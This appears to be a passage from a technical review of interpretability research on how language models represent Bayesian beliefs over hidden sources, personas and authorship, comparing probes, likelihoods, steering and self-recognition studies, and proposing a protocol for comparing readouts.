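One of their illustrations is a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. A reader who starts at an unknown point and sees a 1 can't be sure whether it is the fixed 1 or a random bit, but the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of the fixed 1. If the next symbol is also a 1, the reader can be certain that a 0 follows. The reader's probabilities for the hidden states are called the belief state. If η is the belief state, written as a row of probabilities, then after symbol x it becomes

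$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where each entry of the matrix T^(x) is the probability of emitting x while moving from one given state to another, and **1** is a column of ones. This is Bayes' rule for a source whose state keeps changing.

For a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols, the possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the state. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in a transformer's final layer to the three probabilities in a belief state. The mapped points reproduced the fractal, even for the 80% of inputs left out of the fit. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure alone had not created the fractal.

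In Mess3, belief states and next-symbol probabilities determine each other, so a network that represented only its next prediction would give the same result. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a source that emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. This source has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations agreed closely with distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and much less with differences in the next prediction (R² = 0.31).

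The network thus kept distinctions that didn't affect its next output but would affect later ones. This suggests that activations might also distinguish between different weights in the diary when those weights give "deck" the same probability. But a tester may have to look beyond a single layer, because the 36 belief states could be recovered only from all the layers together.

Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the belief states to make predictions. They point out that a linear representation is not inevitable, since a hand-built transformer solves the three-bit task without one.

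### More than one source

Shai and colleagues extend the idea to people by treating different users as separate sources in one mixture. A model then has to infer which source it is reading and what state that source is in. In the diary example, the source is the writer, and the state is whether the writer is partway through describing a storm or writing a shopping list.

*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) simplifies the problem to biased coins, which have no changing state. Each training sequence comes from one of N coins, and the network has to infer which one from the tosses. With only two coins, the weight on the wrong one shrinks exponentially with the number of tosses. When N is large, another coin nearly always has almost the same bias as the true one, so the loss falls more slowly, as a power of the number of tosses.

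A conversation involves two sources that react to each other. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) trained a transformer on the combined output of two such processes and used a linear probe to recover a separate belief state for each, with R² of at least 0.992. With ten candidates for each of two speakers, separate beliefs need 18 free numbers, whereas a joint distribution over all the pairs needs 99. But separate beliefs can't represent every dependence between the speakers, such as that they are probably from the same family. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) identifies an algorithm that attention can use to update beliefs.

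### Weights on three known sources

The most direct test of weights over sources is in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, by Yan, Yang and Zhong. They trained transformers on three tasks, with three sources in each:

- **Dice.** Each source is a six-sided die with its own bias, and the network sees only the rolls.
- **Regression.** Each source is a list of six coefficients. The network sees inputs together with outputs that the coefficients determine, apart from some noise.
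- **Markov chains.** Each source is a table that gives the probability of every symbol after every other symbol, with six symbols in all.

For each source they calculated a task vector, which is the average of the activations late in that source's sequences minus the average over all three sources. They then tested whether the activations h_t at position t have the form

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_{k=1}^{3} \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t},$$

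where μ_t is the average for that position, θ_k is the task vector of source k, and ν is a vector for the current symbol. The weights β must be non-negative and add up to 1, so the source part of the activations lies in a triangle with the task vectors at its corners.

The formula fitted most layers and positions well. It fitted worst in the last two layers of the Markov network (R² of 0.60 and 0.52), where the activations mostly reflected the upcoming prediction. In all three tasks, the weights followed the exact posterior as the sequence grew. In a middle layer of the Markov network, the weights accounted for 98% of the variation in the posterior, and the source with the largest weight was always the most probable one. Random vectors of the same length accounted for only 16%. The weights still matched the posterior when Yan and colleagues allowed them to be negative, so the match doesn't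 come from forcing the weights to look like probabilities.

The dice result is weaker evidence than it appears, for the same reason as the Mess3 result. If the three dice have sufficiently different biases, the next-roll probabilities determine the weights, so a network that represented only those probabilities would also appear to represent the weights. The Markov chains are a better test because the same weights imply different predictions after different symbols. In the middle layers, the identity of the source explained about 70% of the variation that remained after accounting for the current symbol and the network's output. Those layers evidently contain information about the source beyond the next prediction.

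To test whether the networks use the mixture weights, Yan and colleagues replaced them with random ones and left the rest of the activations alone. They then compared the output with the correct mixture for the new weights, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

| Intervention | Divergence from the target mixture |
|---|---|
| Dice, before the change | 0.11 |
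| Dice, after the change | 0.03 |
| Markov chains, before the change | 0.23 |
| Markov chains, after the change | 0.06 |
| Markov chains, two task vectors swapped | 0.14 |
| Markov chains, all three task vectors swapped | 0.20 |

In the regression task, the typical error fell from 2.8 to 1.1. The swapped vectors lie in the same plane as the correct ones, so their poor results show that each corner stands for a particular source. The network also doesn't simply pick the source with the largest weight. Even a perfect version of that rule would have a divergence of 0.09 for the Markov chains.

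These results help interpret an activation halfway between a sailor and a teacher, which could represent either uncertainty between the two or a single blended character. In these networks, the activation halfway between two sources produces an even mixture of their predictions. A single blended die could give the same predictions, but in unaltered sequences the weights on the sources shift with each new roll as Bayes' rule requires. It is therefore fair to interpret the weights in these small networks as probabilities over sources.

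### Stored sources and learning from context

A network can learn each of three sources separately, but it could hardly do so for everyone who has written on the internet. Yan and colleagues therefore kept three major sources, which supplied 90% of the training sequences, and divided the other 10% among up to 1,024 minor ones.

As in Aswadi and colleagues' experiments, the network behaved as if it were weighing a stored list when there were few minor sources. With many, its predictions came closer to those of a rule that needs no list. For dice, the rule gives face a the probability

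$$p(a) = \frac{n_a + 1}{t + 6},$$

where n_a is the number of times the face has come up in t rolls. After a six, another six and a one, the rule gives a further six a probability of 3/9, or 0.33, compared with 0.43 for a network choosing between the two dice in the earlier example. The counting rule is a Pólya urn that starts with one ball for each face, so it too is Bayesian, with every possible set of biases equally likely at the start.

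Having many sources favors learning this rule. The dice network trained on about 3.8 million sequences, so each minor die would supply about 96,000 of them if there were four, but only about 375 if there were 1,024. With so few sequences per die, the network has little opportunity to learn any one die's biases, while every sequence helps it learn to count. Storing the dice also helps less when there are many, because the list then contains something close to almost any die, and weighing the whole list gives nearly the same predictions as counting.

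Yan and colleagues used Markov chains to separate the effect of the number of sources from the effect of the amount of data per source. With 256 minor sources sharing 10% of the sequences, the network had switched from its stored list of sources to context statistics. When they raised the minor sources' share so that each appeared as often as it would have if only 64 had shared the 10%, the network kept using the stored list. Making the network wider only postponed the switch, from about 32 minor sources in the narrowest network to about 390 in the widest. The network therefore switched mainly because it had too little data per source.

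The two methods use different parts of the activations. Weights on three sources can vary in only two dimensions, but specifying a six-sided die's biases takes five numbers, so the triangle cannot represent every possible die. In networks trained with many minor sources, activations for new dice moved in directions nearly perpendicular to the triangle. Suppressing the triangle's plane removed more than the entire benefit of context for the major dice, but only 12% of it for new dice. Suppressing six directions outside the plane removed 96% of the benefit for new dice and 4% for the major ones.

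A language model's training text includes writing by a few people who have published millions of words and many who have published a page or two. The model would plausibly store the prolific writers and continue everyone else's text using the habits it infers from the context. If so, it might have no stored candidate for an unknown diarist, and a readout over named writers would only show which of them the diarist resembles.

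This would also explain why Xie and colleagues' networks failed on new concepts, since five concepts are few enough to store. But the counting rule works for new dice only because all dice are the same kind of source. A model must learn what kinds of habits people can have before it can estimate a stranger's habits from a page of text.

### Why brackets break the picture

The same paper includes a task on which task vectors fail. The hidden source is one of the 16,796 balanced strings of 20 brackets. The sequence consists of random digits, except that about a quarter of the positions hold the next bracket of the string instead.

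A task vector makes sense only if, after a long context, the activations depend on just the source and the latest symbols. In the three tasks other than the bracket task, the source and the latest symbols explained more than 90% of the variation at the end of the sequence. In the bracket task, the hidden string and the last three brackets left nearly all the variation unexplained at points where a bracket had to match a distant one. The number of brackets still open left 58% to 84% unexplained. Only the complete series of brackets so far left as little as about 3% unexplained, so the network was keeping the history, not just an estimate of the source.

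The picture held for Markov chains in which each symbol depends on the previous ten, so long memory alone is not the problem. It failed for brackets because no fixed number of recent symbols is enough to predict the next one. The belief-state account can still describe this case because, as Shai and colleagues note, a hidden Markov model with infinitely many states can generate matched brackets. The failure therefore shows that one vector per source is too simple a summary, but not that the network's predictions are non-Bayesian.

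A diary has long-range dependence, so in some ways it is closer to the brackets than to the dice. Two passages by the same sailor will leave a network in different states because they describe different events. Averaging over many passages would still give a vector for the sailor, but the activations for any single passage may not settle near it. Yan and colleagues leave open which kinds of natural text have a summary compact enough for their method.

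### Exact beliefs in large models

A researcher can calculate an exact posterior for a large model by putting data from a known source into its context. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with six open language models of up to 9 billion parameters in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave the language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they designed for the study. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the source and the language model.

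Some of that accuracy has little to do with tracking a belief, since the probes also scored surprisingly well on sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before. But for two of the four families of sources, the activations predicted the belief states more accurately than even the correct next-letter probabilities could. When Balcells and colleagues changed the belief state at the last ten letters, the output moved towards the prediction for the new belief. Inserting a random belief did not move it towards that prediction. Since a belief state includes a prediction for the next letter, they could not establish whether the rest of the belief state affects later predictions.

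Balcells and colleagues chose sources that the models already predicted well, so the results may not hold for other sources. The posterior is also over the states of one source, not over several possible sources. This is still stronger evidence than experiments on personas can currently provide, because the results can be compared with a correct answer.

### Three personas in Llama

Yan and colleagues applied their method to personas in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using statements from the same collection as the belief-dynamics experiments. Each context listed up to 128 statements by one persona and ended with the line "Another statement about myself:". The personas were a psychopath, someone interested in science and an agreeable person. They built a task vector for each from other statements and fitted weights to the activations at the end of the last line. For the psychopath's statements, the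 results were as follows:

| Number of statements | Weight on the psychopath | Share of variation that the three vectors explain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| 128 | 0.95 | 0.72 |

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for Llama, so this curve can't be checked against it, though it looks like a posterior settling on the right persona. Both ends of the curve are largely products of the method. With no statements, the three contexts are identical, so the calculation has to return 1/3 for each. At the other end, the task vectors are averages from contexts of 128 statements, so a weight near 1 means that 128 new statements by a persona leave the network in nearly the same state as 128 others did. When Yan and colleagues held out one of the contexts behind each vector and measured it in the same way, its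 weight was 0.94 on average.

Between the two ends, the weight rises too slowly for plain Bayesian updating. The first four statements double the odds on the psychopath against the other two personas combined, from 1:2 to 1:1. If every further four statements doubled them again, the odds after 64 statements would be about 33,000 to 1, but a weight of 0.73 corresponds to odds of less than 3 to 1. This could be because later evidence is heavily discounted, as in the equation of Bigelow and colleagues, or because the weight measures something other than probability.

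Contexts that mix two personas favour the latter explanation. Yan and colleagues combined statements by the psychopath and the science enthusiast, 32 in all, and the weight on the psychopath rose almost in a straight line with the psychopath's share of the statements. Suppose one of the two wrote the whole list, and each statement is only twice as likely to come from its own persona as from the other. Then 24 psychopathic statements and 8 scientific ones would give odds of 2¹⁶ to 1, or about 65,000 to 1, in favour of the psychopath. A posterior over single authors should therefore jump from one persona to the other near the halfway mark. We would expect a straight line if the weight reflected an average of the statements' content.

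The layer results support the same conclusion. Yan and colleagues found that the personas separated best at layer 6 in Llama but at layer 1 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A layer that early could be doing little more than pooling the vocabulary of the statements, which differs a good deal between a psychopath and a science enthusiast.

Another weakness is the short list of candidates. The researchers used only the three of five that were easiest to tell apart, and the weights must add up to 1. Activations unrelated to any of the three would get a weight of 1/3 for each, so the weights alone cannot distinguish even odds among the three from a speaker who is not on the list. The weights also aren't strictly probabilities, because this fit allowed values below 0 or above 1. The science enthusiast's weight reached 1.04 in its own contexts and −0.02 in the psychopath's.

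A second version of the test, using five personas and the yes/no questions from the belief-dynamics experiments, comes closer to connecting the weights with behaviour. The weight on the right persona rose from 0.20 to about 0.7, and its correlation with the log odds of the persona's answer was 0.92. However, both quantities rise with the number of examples, so they would be strongly correlated even if neither affected the other. A better test would be to change the weights and see whether Llama's answers change accordingly. This worked on the dice networks, but Yan and colleagues have not yet tried it on a pretrained model.

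## Authorship claims, likelihoods and activations compared on the same texts

Most of the experiments described so far used one readout on one model, so differences between their results may come from the models or the texts. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, by Asvin G., compares several measures on one post-trained model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. It relates the model's authorship claims to its uncertainty while reading the same texts and to the distances between personas in its activations.

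### Who claims whose summaries

The model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles under each of 22 system prompts of the form "You are" plus a persona, such as a librarian, a teenager, a dragon or Shakespeare. Asvin G. then gave it the summaries under each of 23 prompts, the same 22 plus the default Assistant, asked whether it was the author, and recorded the probability of the answer "Me". The averages of these probabilities form a matrix with a row for each judging persona and a column for each writing persona.

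As the Assistant, the model claimed the Assistant's summaries with a probability of about 0.85, the librarian's with 0.89 and the pirate's with 0.05. For each set of summaries, the persona that wrote them claimed them with the highest probability, and these probabilities average 0.78.

The rest of the matrix falls into two clusters. One contains the Assistant, the librarian, the professor, the academic, the robot and the philosopher, along with the alien and the teenager. The other contains the pirate, the dragon, the samurai, the wizard, the poet, the valley girl and Shakespeare. Personas often claim to have written summaries from their own cluster, but almost never those from the other. The model under the pirate prompt is therefore better at rejecting plain prose than at rejecting summaries written as other colourful characters.

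Claims within the second cluster are often one-sided. The pirate claims the dragon's summaries at 0.97, but the dragon claims the pirate's at only 0.30. Similarly, the dragon claims the poet's at 0.96, but the poet claims the dragon's at only 0.18. A symmetric measure of similarity cannot account for these differences.

A tester also can't read the matrix as weights on candidate authors, which would sum to 1 for each text. The dragon's claim on its own summaries is the highest in the column, so it must be at least 0.97, and the dragon's and pirate's claims on those summaries sum to at least 1.94. These claims are consistent because each prompt gives the model a different identity before asking the question.

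### Agreement when the Assistant judges

Asvin G. computed two further numbers for each persona. One is the distance between the persona's average activations and the Assistant's at layer 5 of 80. The other, called the entropy gap, is

$$G_p = H_{\text{Asst}}(x_p) - H_p(x_p),$$

where x_p stands for the summaries by persona p, and H_e is the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions as it reads them under prompt e. The gap is large if the Assistant is much less certain than the pirate about how a pirate's summary will go on.

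The Assistant's authorship claims fell as either the distance or the entropy gap rose, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.81 respectively. The amount by which a persona's own text was more likely under the persona than under the Assistant also rose with the distance, with a correlation of 0.73.

These correlations across 22 persona averages show that the measures rank the personas similarly, from most to least like the Assistant. They don't show that the measures agree on individual summaries. Activation distance can't be compared for individual summaries because it has only one value per persona.

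### Disagreement when other personas judge

If a persona judges a text by comparing itself with the true writer, its authorship claims should depend on the same gap with the judge in place of the Assistant, which is H_e(x_g) − H_g(x_g) for judge e and writer g. This gap predicts the claims of judges that resemble the Assistant, with correlations of −0.81 for the professor and −0.76 for the librarian, but not those of the pirate, the dragon or Shakespeare. The activation distance between judge and writer is also a poor predictor, with correlations that average −0.26 and range from −0.74 to +0.29.

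A different comparison predicts the claims of the distinctive personas better:

$$D_{e,g} = H_{\text{Asst}}(x_g) - H_e(x_g).$$

The pirate tends to claim authorship of texts that it predicts with less uncertainty than the Assistant does. This comparison doesn't use the true writer's predictions.

How confidently a candidate should claim the diary depends heavily on the alternative author. The diary's log-likelihoods were −100 for the sailor, −102 for the teacher and −104 for the teenager. With even prior odds, the teacher should claim it with probability 0.12 if the alternative is the sailor. If the alternative is instead the Assistant, with an assumed log-likelihood of −110, all three candidates should claim it with probability above 0.99.

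Asvin G. also tried each of the 22 other personas as the fixed point of comparison. For seven of the eight most distinctive judges, the Assistant was among the best three of the 23. This is good evidence that the Assistant has a special role, though the eight judges resemble one another, so they aren't eight independent tests. For Assistant-like judges, the Assistant ranked between 15th and 22nd, and the base model did little better, at 11th to 19th. Nothing tried so far works as a standard of comparison for the Assistant itself.

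A final test predicted the claims of a judge left out of the fitting. It used raw entropy for judges near the Assistant and the comparison with the Assistant for distant ones. The average correlation between predicted and actual claims was 0.47, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. The two formulas appear to have come from the full matrix, so only the cut-off distance and the fitted line were tested on new data.

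### A likelihood-ratio test against the Assistant

Asvin G. proposes that the model carries out an implicit Bayesian test. Under the prompt for persona e, it weighs "I wrote this" against "someone else did", and the Assistant stands in for someone else:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{Me}\mid x)}{p(\text{Someone else}\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(\text{Me})}{p(\text{Someone else})} + \log q_e(x) - \log q_{\text{Asst}}(x),$$

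where q_e(x) is the probability of the text under that prompt. The system prompt supplies persona e, and the model could reach the Assistant by removing the persona's offset in activation space. Nothing in the context supplies the true writer, so that comparison is unavailable.

The weak point is the claim about offsets. Persona vectors start from the Assistant because researchers compute them by subtracting the Assistant's average. Subtracting the librarian's average instead would describe the same activations as offsets from the librarian. The geometry alone doesn't give the network a way to use the Assistant's predictions, and Asvin G. did not test whether the network uses them.

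The matrix analysis also uses entropy where the theory requires likelihood. A model that is confidently wrong about a text has low entropy but assigns the text a low likelihood. For example, if the model gives one word a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is only 0.06 nats, but the surprise is 4.6 nats when the second word appears.

Memorised passages, such as the Declaration of Independence, are a counterexample to any rule based on entropy alone, because the model predicts them easily but answers that it did not write them. A test with only two hypotheses does not include a famous author as a possible source, so the account needs at least a third hypothesis. In support of this, Asvin G. found that the model can name famous authors from short snippets, and that this ability shares layers and token positions with recognising its own text.

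Steering gives causal evidence, but on a narrower question than the proposed test addresses. Asvin G. pushed the activations in layers 0 to 28 along a direction associated with the entropy of upcoming predictions. Without steering, the Assistant claimed its own summaries at 0.85 and human ones at 0.16. A strong push towards low entropy raised both to about 0.99, and the opposite push lowered both to about 0.05. The direction therefore controls how readily the model claims any text, and at these strengths the model no longer distinguishes its own text from other people's.

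The effect of steering also depends on which tokens are steered. When Asvin G. steered only the tokens before the summary, authorship claims on human text rose from 0.16 to 0.71. Steering only the summary's tokens, in either direction, reduced claims on the model's own text to about 0.06. If claims depended only on how predictable the summary was, steering its tokens towards low entropy should have increased them. Asvin G. suggests that the model keeps a running measure of uncertainty over the whole context. The results fit this explanation, but they don't show that the model compares anything with the Assistant.

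The results above all come from one model and one-sentence summaries. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that most models do poorly when asked whether they wrote a text, largely because they almost never say that they did. The companion paper, *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026), found that models of about 70 billion parameters had 0.1 to 0.4 nats less entropy when reading their own replies than when reading other models' replies. The difference was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters.

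### When answers and activations disagree

G. and Lindsey also separated this drop in entropy from the model's explicit reports about who wrote a text. They sometimes inserted the opening words of Llama's reply, then asked Llama whether anyone had inserted them. Replacing the stored activations for the user's request could reverse the answer. The part of the replacement along the directions for entropy and surprise had no effect, and the remainder reproduced the whole reversal. Low entropy and a correct report can therefore both reflect who wrote a text while depending on different computations.

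Some models distinguish their own messages internally but don't recognise them when asked. Tran (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, found this internal distinction in 13 of 25 open models. Six of the 13 failed to recognise their own messages, and no model without the distinction recognised them. Editing a few directions per layer removed recognition in all seven cases tried. The edit also changed the role a model took in a game with no questions about authorship, so the distinction affects more than whether a model recognises its messages.

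*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) makes a more detailed comparison. Laubrock had six base models and their post-trained versions judge whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, and trained probes on the models' activations for the same texts. The study measured how well each readout separated human from AI texts using d′, which is roughly the distance between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means the readout doesn't separate the groups, and a negative d′ means it ranks them the wrong way round.

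On short chat messages, the probes had a median d′ of 1.35. The answers of the post-trained Gemma 3 12B had a d′ of −0.81, meaning they tended to rate the human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones. A bias against answering "AI" can't explain this, because it would lower every text's score without reversing their order. A classifier using word frequencies reached 1.73, so the messages did contain information that distinguished the two groups.

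Post-training lowered the d′ of the models' answers by 0.34 on average, but mostly raised it when the models judged whether negated statements were true, such as one saying that an Indian city is not in China. On these statements, the d′ of the Apertus model's answers rose from −0.88 to 4.54, the highest measurable value, while the d′ of probes was 4.54 both before and after post-training. Post-training can therefore weaken or strengthen the agreement between a model's answers and probe results.

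Probes often do better than the model's own answers in other studies too. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* reports on a very small model that answered Yes in all 1,200 trials of a balanced test, while a probe was right in 90% of them. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.044 on average, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities.

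Likelihoods can miss information that activations contain, depending on what is in the context, so the two are comparable only if both are measured with the same context. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had models summarise news articles and then tried to distinguish these summaries from human ones. With the article in the context, both likelihoods and a classifier trained on activations succeeded almost perfectly. Without the article, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B still ranked a model summary above a human one 99% of the time, but likelihoods did so only 48% of the time. For a Ministral model, likelihoods did so only 32% of the time, meaning that the human summaries were usually easier for it to predict than its own.

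### From a decoded belief to a choice

These studies show whether the activations contain the right answer, but not whether the model acts on a graded belief as Bayes' rule requires. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a user's hidden preferences. The user repeatedly chooses one of three flights, and the model has to infer how much the user cares about departure time, duration, stops and price before recommending the next flight. An exact calculation gives the correct belief after each choice.

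They compared two copies of Gemma-2 9B. One had been fine-tuned on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant and the other on the flights the users actually preferred. Agreement with the ideal assistant was as follows:

| | Trained on Bayesian recommendations | Trained on users' preferences |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own recommendation | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Recommendation calculated from the probed belief | 0.86 | 0.78 |
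| The model's recommendation after a change to its belief | 0.77 | 0.52 |

In the second row, a formula chose the flight using the belief a probe decoded from the activations. Its choices scored 0.09 higher than the second model's own recommendations, so this model's activations contained information about the user that its recommendations didn't use. In the third row, where chance is about 0.5, the researchers changed the encoded belief and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should. The recommendation often did in the first model and hardly ever did in the second.

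When Tsvilodub and colleagues put the first model's beliefs into the second, the second model's score rose from 0.52 to 0.61, well below 0.77. The models therefore differed both in their beliefs and in how they used them. Editing one token at one layer had no effect, while the successful edits covered eight layers and more than thirty tokens. If a small edit fails, that is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use what a probe finds.

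The same calculation would work for personas. A tester could put the probed weights into the mixture formula and compare the predicted next words with the model's own.

Strong models may be more consistent than the small models used in most of these experiments. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 16 questions and decisions about each of many cases, such as whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf. For the best models, one inferred degree of belief per case predicted the responses well, and a single stated probability provided over 90% of that predictive power. But all 16 responses were answers to a user, so their agreement doesn't establish that continuations in another voice would reflect the same belief.

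### A protocol for comparing readouts

1. Collect unpublished texts by known authors, including some who fit none of the candidates. Have every kind of author write about the same subjects, and keep the authors used for training out of the test.
2. Give every readout the same candidates, plus "none of these".
3. Run each readout on a fresh copy of the same context, in both the base and the post-trained model, with identical wording.
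4. Repeat the probe with shuffled author labels, and train a classifier that sees only the words.
5. Score each readout against the true authors with the logarithmic score. Then measure the total variation distance between readouts for each text separately.
6. Shift the activations along the probe's direction and see which readouts move. Compare the result with random shifts of the same size.

The second step matters because a missing author can bias the errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes an audit by Wyss and Overdorf that found no measurable demographic bias when the true author was on the list. When the author was removed, wrong attributions tended to go to people in the author's demographic group. For a probe, "none" is an extra class trained on texts by people outside the list. For likelihoods, it is the part of the unprompted probability that the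 candidates don't account for, which is hard to measure. The three diary candidates together would give an unprompted log-likelihood of −101.30. A measured value only 0.11 higher, −101.19, would leave 10% of the probability for someone else, and slightly rewording the prompt could easily shift the log-likelihood by that much.

In Laubrock's study, probes trained on shuffled labels fell to chance, as expected, but a probe trained on newspaper articles ranked chat messages the wrong way round. Probes should therefore be calibrated on the kind of text being studied, such as diaries. Comparing probes with a classifier that sees only the words is a separate check. Garg found that every published probe used to steer a model's representation of its user scored below such a classifier.

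Stating the prior in the prompt is a useful extra check. When Laubrock raised the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%, the log odds should have risen by ln 16, or 2.77 nats. The base models' log odds moved by 6% to 51% of that amount. For five of the six post-trained models, they moved by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount, too much for those models' answers to be calibrated posteriors.

Reasoning also needs to be the same for all readouts. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua, 2026) compared predictions of customers' behaviour while holding the model fixed. In 12 of 13 comparisons, predictions read off before the model wrote a rationale ranked the outcomes better than those it gave afterwards.

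### The protocol applied to the diary

Suppose that a tester runs all this on the anonymous diary. Both models continue it as plain text, so that the Assistant doesn't simply reply. Every number here is invented:

| Readout | Model | Sailor | Teacher | Teenager | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihoods | Base | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Continuations | Base | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
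| Probe | Base | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Likelihoods | Post-trained | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Continuations | Post-trained | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Probe | Post-trained | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Forced-choice answer | Post-trained | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The base model's three readouts are within 0.04 of each other in total variation distance, which is less than the sampling error of 100 continuations. If they agreed as closely on the other test texts, a mixture over speakers would be the natural interpretation. An intervention could strengthen that interpretation. If the tester shifts the activations by an amount that lowered the log odds of sailor against teacher by 2 nats on other diaries, the sailor's share of continuations should fall from 0.62 to about 0.22, and the teacher's should rise from 0.25 to about 0.65.

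In the post-trained model, the continuations differ from the probe's reading by 0.34. This would suggest that post-training narrowed the next-speaker weights while the evidence for a teacher remained in the activations, much as models can describe distributions that they fail to sample from. But the probe's reading of 0.63 doesn't show that the network's own weights are still spread out, because a probe trained on true authorship can't reveal a new preference for sailors. If even a broad shift towards the teacher left the continuations unchanged, and the word classifier also returned about 0.63, the probe would probably be detecting vocabulary that the model doesn't use to choose a speaker.

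The forced-choice answer is the only readout that favours the teacher. If swapping the options reverses it, their order caused the answer. If the answers rank sailors' and teachers' diaries in the wrong order across the test set, the model is misreading the question, as Laubrock's models did. If the answers are instead the most accurate readout, the model has information about diarists that it doesn't use when it continues their diaries.

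Other disagreements would suggest different causes. If the base model's likelihoods were spread out but its continuations were all by the sailor, the tester should first check the sampling settings, and then whether the model would ever, unprompted, produce a teacher like the one described. If continuations gave "none" 0.40 and the forced choice gave it 0.02, the list would probably be missing a candidate, and the question would be pushing the model towards the listed names.

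The tester could also give the post-trained model each persona's prompt in turn and ask whether it wrote the diary. Claims of 0.95 from the sailor, 0.90 from the teacher and 0.80 from the teenager would be consistent with the table, because all three could predict the diary better than the Assistant does.
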